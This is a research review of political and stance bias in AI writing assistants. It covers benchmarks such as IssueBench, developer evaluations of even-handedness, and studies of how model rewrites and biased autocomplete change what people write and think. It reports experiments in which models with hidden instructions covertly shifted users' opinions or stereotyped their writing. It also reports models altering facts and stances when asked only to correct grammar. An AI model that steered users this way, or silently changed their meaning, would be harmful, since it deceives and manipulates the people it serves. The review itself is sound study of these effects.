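The early tests gave models questionnaires rather than writing tasks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Other researchers used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a map of political views.

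Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, object that few users ask a model such questions. They also cite earlier work which found that models often express a different stance when restricted to multiple choice than they do in free text. A model could tick "disagree" on a meat tax and still write a favourable essay about one, and a person who asked for the essay would not see the multiple-choice answer.

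### How IssueBench works

Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations with models. They removed messages that were not in English or were plainly irrelevant, such as requests for code, and used GPT-4 to find about 32,100 that were political in a broad sense. They then used software to group similar messages and identified 212 issues in the groups, ranging from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

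About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 different templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that favoured a side. They kept the spelling mistakes, so one template reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) left out requests to rewrite, summarise or translate a text, as they explain in an earlier version of *IssueBench*. The test therefore covers drafting from scratch and omits much of what people ask of a writing assistant.

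Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 3,916 templates with 212 issues in three framings gives 2,490,576 prompts. To save computing time, the researchers tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts per model.

Another model, Llama-3.1 70B, then labelled the stance of every response on a scale from 1 to 5. A response labelled 1 presents only the case in favour, and one labelled 5 presents only the case against. A 2 or a 4 means the response is overwhelmingly one-sided but makes a small concession, and a 3 means it is neutral or roughly balanced. Refusals have their own label. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. Llama made more mistakes, but it mostly confused entirely one-sided responses with those that made a small concession,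 and it almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one. The results are therefore more reliable about which side a text takes than about how much it concedes.

### What the models favoured

Röttger and colleagues count a stance as consistent if at least half of a model's responses on an issue have the same label. With neutral framing, every model had a consistent stance on more than 70 per cent of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of those, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44.

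Its most negative texts were about subjects like domestic violence, racism and the Holocaust, where hardly anyone would want balance. It was most reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion and genetic engineering, and most positive about gender diversity, helping the homeless, reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. Americans disagree about some of that last group, so many users would get a draft that argues against their view unless they asked for something else.

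Some of this lean may come from how the researchers phrased the issues. "The ethics of abortion" is a topic to discuss, while "helping the homeless" is an action people have reasons to take. Most people would probably also write favourably about helping the homeless. Without human essays written from the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the lean comes from the model.

Users can usually override a model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 issues when the prompt framed them positively, and consistently unfavourable texts on 197 when the prompt framed them negatively. But it often added an unrequested concession, and did so consistently on 77 of the positively framed issues. Across all ten models, the more positive a model was about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a purely negative text about it.

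The models also resembled one another. Röttger and colleagues compared how two models' responses spread over the labels, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two models' proportions for each label and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

and it runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no label in common. Averaged over all issues, it stayed below 0.03 for every pair of models. This sounds smaller than it is. Suppose that one model writes favourably about an issue 60 per cent of the time and neutrally the rest of the time, while another does the reverse. Their divergence on that issue is only 0.029, although they have different consistent stances. The models were certainly alike overall, but a low average leaves room for visible differences on particular issues. The largest differences concerned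 Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, were often neutral about internet restrictions in China, where the others were critical, and often positive about China's political system.

The researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using data from iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour), their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, while the models consistently opposed it. Twenty issues are a small sample, and the website's volunteers may not be typical voters.

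### Newer models and the Swedish election

The responses in *IssueBench* date from November 2024 and July 2025. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six models in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy propositions from online voter guides, which match people with parties, and added ten of their own. Combining these with 77 translated templates and three framings gave 24,717 Swedish prompts for each model. The table shows how many of the 107 propositions each model treated consistently when the framing was neutral.

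| Model | Consistently in favour | Consistently neutral | No consistent stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model consistently opposed any proposition, probably in part because the "neutral" prompts were not very neutral. One was to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that argues for the euro there is only following instructions.

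The five models other than Grok seem largely to have written in favour of whatever the prompt proposed. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores mean support, they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though these proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, the conservative side both times. It also scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, where the others averaged close to zero. These contrasts are better evidence of a political lean than the 50 propositions that Grok supported, because simply following the prompt can't explain them.

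All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The distances are also hard to interpret. The voter guides code each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would still be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. The six models were 1.45 to 1.52 points from the Social Democrats, which is within that range.

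GPT and Grok differ much more in the table than their similarity in *IssueBench* would suggest. Companies may have made their models less alike since 2025, or policy propositions may reveal differences that broad topics do not. The exact counts are provisional because another model labelled the responses and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human labels.

The models followed explicit instructions well in Swedish too. On average, they followed a positive framing in 83 to 93 per cent of responses and a negative one in at least 97 per cent. Their default stances therefore matter most to people who don't specify a side.

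### What developers count as neutral

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The neutral question about young motherhood is "Are young moms happy?", while the strongly conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. OpenAI allows the model to match the user's tone but expects its reasoning, facts and coverage of each side to stay neutral in every version.

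In OpenAI's test of political bias, a model grades the answers. It penalises those that dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, or refuse without a good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions moved the models further from neutrality than strongly worded conservative ones did. The reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score either.

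OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show signs of political bias. This is compatible with *IssueBench* because the estimate covers all of ChatGPT's responses, few of which answer politically slanted questions. Bias could be far more common in essays on contested issues.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality differently, as equal treatment. It tests models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request, such as for a persuasive essay, from opposite political sides. A model loses marks if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others,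 including GPT-5, without them, so small gaps between companies mean little.

A model could get a perfect score on Anthropic's test by writing an equally good essay for whichever side the user names, and still favour one side whenever the user names none. *IssueBench* would detect that default. Grok 4, for example, was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, but its successor stood out as conservative on several Swedish issues. These results are compatible because the version, language and task all differed, but a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

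Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader, which might favour Claude's own responses. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human raters in a similar exercise by Anthropic. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, as two models may make the same mistakes. They also applied the criterion differently in some cases. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

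Anthropic was still testing its models for political even-handedness in June 2026. The company acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and what counts as a fault depends on the definition chosen. If a user asks for a speech against a new road and the model adds a paragraph on the road's benefits, *IssueBench* counts the addition as a mild distortion of the request. Anthropic reports acknowledgement of opposing views separately, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on that measure, at 46 per cent.

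### Stance in essays about boxing and the lottery

Political tests measure which side a model takes, but linguists also study hedges, boosters and other signs of a writer's attitude. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) summarizes five comparisons of 145 essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT on the same topics, such as transport, boxing and the lottery. The students asked readers more questions and made more personal asides, while ChatGPT relied on connectives such as "moreover" and phrases such as "the role of". Because all five comparisons use the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

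Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, report the comparison of stance markers. The table gives the number per 1,000 words.

| | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mentions | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| All stance markers | 12.26 | 37.55 |

The students used three times as many markers overall as ChatGPT. They referred to themselves as "I" 243 times, and ChatGPT did so once. ChatGPT used fewer markers than even the mechanical engineers in Hyland's older study of research articles, who used 19.8. The students used more than the average researcher, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that some students may have overused them.

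The model was ChatGPT 4.0, which is now old, and it received a fixed prompt for each topic. The transport prompt asked for 16 persuasive essays of about 500 words "on the topic of transport", without naming a position to defend. A newer model, or the same one told to argue from personal conviction, might produce quite different counts. Hyland warns that the findings may shift as the systems change.

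Jiang and Hyland's own word lists seem to complicate their conclusion that ChatGPT lacks the ability to adopt a strong perspective. ChatGPT used "must" as a booster 83 times and the students, whose texts were slightly longer, used it 84 times, so ChatGPT's rate was at least as high. ChatGPT also used "essential" 39 times, to the students' five. "Would" accounts for a fifth of all the students' markers. Students who argue about what would happen if Britain banned boxing need that word more often than someone writing a general essay about boxing.

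A text with few markers can also take a very firm stance, since deleting "perhaps" makes a writer sound surer. In *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (2025), Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT made considerably more unqualified assertions than the students did and relied more on appeals to shared knowledge. A writer who opens with "As everyone knows" treats the reader's agreement as settled, which is a strong form of alignment in Du Bois's triangle. ChatGPT's essays therefore seem to have lacked a visible author more than they lacked a stance. Someone who adopts such a draft may sound more certain and less personal than they are.

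### Does the language change the values?

In *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models*, Durmus and colleagues gave a model questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in different countries. When the questions were in English, the model's answers tended to be closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not necessarily bring the answers closest to the opinions of people who speak the language, as it would if the model had learned a separate outlook from each language. Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's opinions, but sometimes towards a stereotype. These are multiple-choice tests, with the weaknesses described above.

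Writing tasks also give mixed results. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted *IssueBench* to 60 issues from American and Chinese news and gave the prompts to two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted differences in bias better than the prompt language did. The Chinese-English gap that Waight and colleagues found likewise appeared only on questions about China.

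A person who asks a model to write in another language therefore cannot count on getting that language's usual attitudes. A Swedish company might receive a letter in fluent Swedish with an American degree of enthusiasm, and a test on political issues would not reveal this. Such attitudes are a large part of what people mean by culture. To detect them, researchers would need ordinary texts from each country, such as complaints, refusals and condolences, and readers who know what is normal there.

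### From texts to people

All of these measures score text that nobody had to use. A real user may delete a paragraph she disagrees with, ask for another draft, or send the first one without reading it. The tests also give each issue equal weight, although people ask for help with some far more often than others. If most people who request an essay on reducing carbon emissions already want lower emissions, the model's favourable draft changes little, however consistent its stance is. The same draft could matter a good deal if many of them are students who have not made up their minds. Researchers also can't tell from a score whether readers notice the stance or react against it. They can learn this only by studying people as they write and read.

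## Does AI help change the position a writer puts on paper?

People who use a model to help write a letter, an essay or a review usually put their own names on the result. If the help has changed the stance, readers will attribute the new stance to the writer. Researchers have looked for such changes by comparing what people write with and without a model, and by giving models texts that people had already written. Whether writers come to believe the new stance is a separate question.

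### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They gave 55 participants a chatbot, and the other 45 wrote alone. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

Many of the 55 barely used the chatbot, so before running the analysis the researchers split them into people who had ignored it or used it only for information and advice, and people who had relied on it heavily for the writing. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. Working backwards from the reported significance test suggests shares of roughly 70 per cent for the heavy users and 40 per cent for those who wrote alone. The test covers 71 people, so if it includes everyone who wrote alone, there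 were only 26 heavy users.

Those 26 people chose to be heavy users. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would perhaps have written a neutral one anyway. The trial randomized only access to the chatbot, so the fair comparison is between all 55 people who had it and all 45 who did not. If the light users were no more neutral than the people who wrote alone, the difference in that comparison would be about half the difference for heavy users, and a trial of this size could easily miss it.

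The transcripts raise another doubt, because two heavy users requested much of the balance in their essays. One asked for ideas and then dictated a thesis, that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The other asked for an objective opening, then a subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both. Still, the first writer may have got the thesis from the chatbot, whose list of ideas had already suggested that money matters less once basic needs are met.

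Heavy users of AI said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. Evidently, writers can submit a text even when they notice that it doesn't sound like them.

Even light use of AI can shift a writer's stance slightly. One person showed the chatbot a draft saying you can "clearly see" that money is not a necessity for happiness. After two rounds of suggestions, the essay said that money is "not strictly necessary". The argument is the same, but the new wording drops the booster "clearly" and adds the qualifier "strictly".

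### Giving writers a biased assistant

An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning people to assistants with different stances and requiring everyone to use them. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues did this with 123 university students in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026). Each student read a short biography of an imaginary graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs that were identical except for the name and pronouns.

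Forty students wrote without a model. Another 41 used Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions, and 42 used the same model with hidden instructions to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women. Students who used a model had to send it at least three messages.

A program then classed each sentence of the plans as agentic (describing achievement or independence) or communal (describing warmth or cooperation). The researchers also counted the recommended occupation as matching the stereotype if more than 60 per cent of its American workers share the graduate's gender.

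| | Agentic sentences in plans for men | Agentic sentences in plans for women | Plans with a stereotypical occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral model | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| Biased model | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

Nearly all of the biased model's effect was on the plans for women. The students passed on only part of its bias. The gap between men and women was 24 percentage points in their plans, compared with 34 when the model wrote plans by itself. None of the students who used a model reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions, and those with the biased model rated their model's influence on their recommendations slightly lower than those with the neutral model did.

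Because the assistants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that an assistant's stance can end up in what people write. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, since Hossain and colleagues had told theirs to stereotype. They also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce the stereotyping students would do on their own. That is possible, but the difference is small, at 18 of 40 plans (45 per cent) against 16 of 41 (39 per cent).

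In an earlier experiment, Wambsganss and co-authors (2023) studied students who wrote peer feedback in German with a model's suggestions. They found no significant gender bias in either the suggestions or the feedback. Hossain and colleagues think the students picked up no bias because the suggestions had none, which fits the results of their own neutral condition.

Writers also bring their own stances. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé, in which biased word suggestions made people's stories more stereotypical, but suggestions that went against the stereotype did not remove it. An assistant may be better at strengthening a stance the writer already half holds than at replacing it. Suggesting single words is a weak form of help, though, and a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs might influence the writer's stance more.

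An assistant can have a slant without being given biased instructions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked Indian and American participants to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some participants had an autocomplete tool based on ChatGPT. Its suggestions made their writing more alike and more Western in style, with less cultural nuance.

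Adopting a Western style can change a writer's stance. Someone writing about Diwali doesn't need to explain the lamps and sweets unless her readers are unfamiliar with the festival. If she accepts a suggested explanation, she is now addressing outsiders and takes a slightly more distant stance toward the festival herself.

### What models do to finished essays

In their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues tested the models without users. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars from a collection made in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The collection includes each writer's first draft, an expert's feedback on it and the writer's revision. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of request: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, correct the grammar, finish it, or expand it. They tried each request with and without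 the expert's feedback.

When the writers revised their own essays, they made modest changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models also used 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, which made the essays less personal and more descriptive.

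One student's draft opens with friends who hit a tree on a slippery road on their way to a birthday celebration. The student grants that self-driving cars could help disabled people and the environment, but doubts that computers are as reliable as their supporters think. The table compares this draft with the student's own revision and three of GPT-5-mini's versions.

| Version | Position on self-driving cars | The accident |
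|---|---|---|
| First draft | Wary of them, and would not buy one | The friends swerved on a slippery road |
| Student's own revision | Society should not popularise them, and the student would not buy one | The same |
| Grammar correction | Wary of them, and would not buy one | The same |
| General revision | Supports their development and careful introduction, but would not buy one now | Impaired judgement and a lapse of attention also played a part |
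| Expansion | Supports regulated deployment, but would not buy one until safeguards exist | The narrator remembers laughter, distraction and being in a rush |

The student and the model revised the same draft in opposite directions. The general revision also changed the facts. The draft mentions tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers in general but never says they caused this crash. A student who handed in the general revision would be blaming injured friends for something the draft did not accuse them of.

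The grammar correction kept the student's conclusion but also changed the content. The student wrote that self-driving cars would be electric and therefore good for the environment. The corrected version says that they could be good for the environment if they are electric. It also adds a final sentence weighing the technology's benefits against its risks.

Abdulhai and colleagues stress that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but in their measurements these alterations were much smaller than those produced by other requests. By one measure, and without the expert's feedback, GPT-5-mini's grammar corrections moved the essays about a fifth as far as its similar-length rewrites did, and Gemini's about a ninth as far. By another measure, adding the feedback roughly tripled the effect of the grammar request. This is unsurprising, because the feedback asked for changes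 to the content, which conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar.

### Does distance measure meaning?

These measures of movement come from sentence embeddings. If **a** and **b** are the lists of numbers that represent two texts, a common measure of how alike they are is the cosine similarity,

**a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

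*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) applied this measure to 300 personal stories rewritten by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for two random stories. Van Nuenen concludes that the models changed mainly the form of the stories, not their content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding program in part of their work and concluded that models change meaning.

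The two conclusions rest on different comparisons. Van Nuenen compares rewrites with unrelated stories, while Abdulhai and colleagues compare them with the writers' own revisions. A rewrite can be much closer to its original than to an unrelated story and still differ from the original more than the writer's own revision would.

Neither comparison can show whether the writer's position changed. "I would buy one" and "I would not buy one" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. Evidence that models change positions therefore has to come from reading the texts. The before-and-after essays are convincing examples, but a count of how many of the 86 conclusions changed under each kind of request would be more useful than any embedding distance.

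### Where the narrator stands

Van Nuenen also measured stance more directly, by counting expressions that show how narrators relate to their own experience. The table shows how these counts changed when a model was asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning. The changes are in standard deviations, so common and rare expressions can be compared.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Abstract nouns, such as "situation" or "realization" | +0.58 |
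| Looking back, such as "I now realize" | +0.49 |
| Causal links, such as "because" | −0.47 |
| Clauses about doing or perceiving something | −0.31 |

The narrators of the rewritten stories less often speak from the middle of events and more often look back on events they already understand. In Du Bois's triangle, this is a change in how speakers position themselves, and it can occur even when every event in the story stays the same.

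Models can also make a speaker sound more insistent. In one transcript, a health insurer's finance chief gives friendly career advice, saying "I wouldn't just shut yourself off" to opportunities. Gemini was asked only to rewrite the passage, but in its version the speaker urges people never to close themselves off to the unknown.

Better instructions help somewhat. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change across 13 features of style fell by 32 per cent, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. The rewrites had almost as many clauses about doing and perceiving as the originals, but they still had fewer causal links and more looking back. Van Nuenen suggests that such instructions are better at stopping models from adding things than from taking things out.

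The instruction to preserve voice could also backfire. One narrator, after cheering up a stranger online, described feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude's version keeps the facts but makes the joy calmer and more reflective. It describes a quiet happiness that settles softly, and adds that the narrator did not feel proud.

Hossain and colleagues got a more encouraging result by changing the instructions. With neutral instructions instead of biased ones, the gap between men and women in the plans that their model wrote by itself fell from 34 percentage points to 2. Instructions about a particular, known slant may work better than a general request to respect someone's voice because they specify more clearly what the model should do.

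Newer models still have this problem. The three models Van Nuenen tested date from early 2026 and are more capable than the ones that edited the essays on self-driving cars, yet they also made people's writing more formal and less personal. The size of the change varied widely, averaging 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Switching models could therefore help a writer more than asking a model to preserve her voice.

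### Peer reviews

People may take more care over professional writing than over an essay for a paid study. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore looked at peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Peer reviews are utilitarian writing in which the stance matters, because organisers use them to decide whether to accept a paper. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see who had written each review. Even so, a detection program classified 21 per cent of about 75,000 reviews as AI-written.

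The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had each received one AI-written review and one human review. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7 per cent, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point.

GPT-4o also labelled up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. The table shows how often some labels appeared, as a percentage of the possible labels.

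| | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 5.76 | 3.89 |
| Clarity as a weakness | 4.62 | 1.93 |
| Relevance as a strength | 3.45 | 2.35 |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| Scalability as a weakness | 1.08 | 2.28 |

Complaints about unclear writing were more than twice as common in human reviews as in AI-written ones. A researcher whose unclear paper gets only AI-written reviews may never find out that people struggle to follow it. The AI-written reviews more often mentioned scalability, or whether a method would still work on a much larger problem.

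Both kinds of review cover the same papers, so differences in paper quality can't explain why the AI-written ones are more favorable. But the reviewers were different people. Someone who hands a review to a model may know or care less about the subject, and might have given a generous score anyway. The reviewer may also have chosen the score and left only the prose to the model. Like the comparison with heavy users in the essay trial, this one shows a difference but not how much of it the model caused.

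A University of Warwick study of 4,820 student reports written over ten years found a similar change, with the language becoming more formal and more positive since 2022. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but the researchers did not measure which students had used it.

### Can a model edit without changing meaning?

Human editors and templates change stances too. A complaints form with a box for "desired outcome" makes an angry customer sound businesslike. Van Nuenen places AI rewriting in a long line of such interventions, along with transcription and editorial correction. The student who was wary of self-driving cars openly opposed them in a revision made after an expert's feedback, which was a bigger change of position than the model's grammar correction made.

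The studies compare models with authors who revised their own work, not with professional editors, so they can't show that a model distorts more than an editor would. There are still reasons to treat the two differently. An editor usually marks the changes and can explain them, and the author can dispute them. A chatbot often returns a clean new text, so the writer has to compare it with the old one line by line to see what changed. Models also seem to push many writers in the same direction, while an editor's habits affect only the writers that editor works with.

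It is also debatable what a faithful edit is. Abdulhai and colleagues think a model should produce what the writer would have written with enough time and effort. This suits a confident writer who is short of time, but it works much less well for a tenant who has just started learning English. Even with a whole weekend, she might not manage a letter that sounds as firm as she feels. A model that makes her letter firmer changes the stance of her draft, but brings it closer to the one she holds.

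There is little evidence on how often this happens. Everyone in the essay trial was a native speaker, so it left out non-native speakers, who have the most to gain. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI wrote longer essays, with shorter sentences and simpler vocabulary, and that independent graders rated these essays more highly. The graders judged quality, so we don't know whether the essays were closer to what the students wanted to say. The words in van Nuenen's rewritten stories were 8.5 per cent longer on average than those in the originals, but the students' simpler vocabulary suggests that inflated prose is avoidable.

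A model can correct a misspelling without affecting a writer's stance, but preserving that stance is harder once the model may choose new words. One of van Nuenen's narrators, describing a break-up, wrote "I can't stop crying", and GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying". The two sentences make the same claim, but the second sounds calmer. Van Nuenen points out that we don't yet know which of these changes human readers notice.

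The writer is the best judge of whether an edit has kept her meaning. Researchers could show writers their draft next to a model's version, with every change marked, and have them accept or reject each change. If writers rejected most of the changes in stance, it would be fair to call those changes distortions. If they accepted most of them, the models would often be giving writers the stance they had wanted to express.

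## Do people come to hold the stance of the text?

Researchers have to ask people what they think after writing or reading a text to learn whether they have adopted its attitude. Nearly all the experiments that do this use texts about disputed public questions, such as the death penalty, rather than notices or manuals.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first experiment on whether writing with a model changes opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that used GPT-3 to suggest a continuation whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the people with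 the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in the second of two experiments reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The two experiments involved 2,582 people in total, and the researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance.

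*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. The survey that followed hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

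For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions supported the liberal or the conservative side, depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards that side, but the control group did not.

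Few people noticed the slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people given an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, people whose views differed from the model's suggestions were more likely to notice the slant, but only 30 per cent of them found the suggestions unbalanced.

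Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, but participants told about the assistant's bias, whether beforehand or straight afterwards, shifted no less than the others. Warnings did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, where participants judged whether tissue samples showed a disease, first with an AI system's recommendations and then without them. Those warned about errors picked up less of the system's bias. They had a rule for diagnosing the samples, based on the proportion of dark and light cells, so a suspicious person could check each recommendation. Someone writing about fracking has no such rule and can't work out from a warning how far to correct.

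### Reacting to suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people are thinking as they write with an opinionated assistant. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, replaying it on screen and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking.

In classical theories of writing, writers search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a second or two of silence, often before the writer had finished a thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Writers then decided whether to keep the suggestion, mostly by asking whether they agreed with it, and some kept anything that did not contradict what they had planned to say. They then made the text their own by changing a few words or adding a personal experience. Bhat and colleagues call this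 reactive writing, in which the writer judges a suggestion rather than first working out what they think.

A writer can agree with every suggestion a model makes and still produce a text with a stance they didn't intend. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong", and ended up with a much more critical text. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the model offered. Even a rejected suggestion could influence what they wrote, because some participants went on to argue against it and so wrote about the model's topic instead of their own.

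Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. The odds that the writer discussed it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. An increase of that size would raise the share of writers mentioning a topic themselves from, say, 20 per cent to 29 per cent. These two ratios probably overstate the model's influence, because an autocomplete tool continues whatever the person is already writing about. The differences between the groups don't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

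The reactive account explains how the essay changes. Older psychology offers several reasons why the writer's opinion might follow, and Sterling Williams-Ceci listed three of them for Dolan:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** People dislike a mismatch between what they have written and what they believe, so they adjust the belief they report.
- **Self-perception.** People without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written a critical essay about fracking may conclude that they must be against it.
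- **Biased scanning.** After working with arguments for one side, people find those arguments easier to recall when a survey asks what they think.

Dissonance and self-perception require the person to have written something in the model's favour, whereas biased scanning only requires them to have thought about its arguments. A preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed the suggestions' stronger effect, compared with the list, partly to people working biased views into their own text. The published abstract concludes only that easier access to the biased information cannot fully explain the influence. That caution seems right, because a list that people read once before they start is easier to forget than suggestions that keep appearing while they write. The list's weaker effect therefore does not settle which explanation is correct.

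About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. That would count in favour of biased scanning, unless what they wrote themselves also leaned towards the model's position. But in Williams-Ceci's own words, attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could just mean that the average included them.

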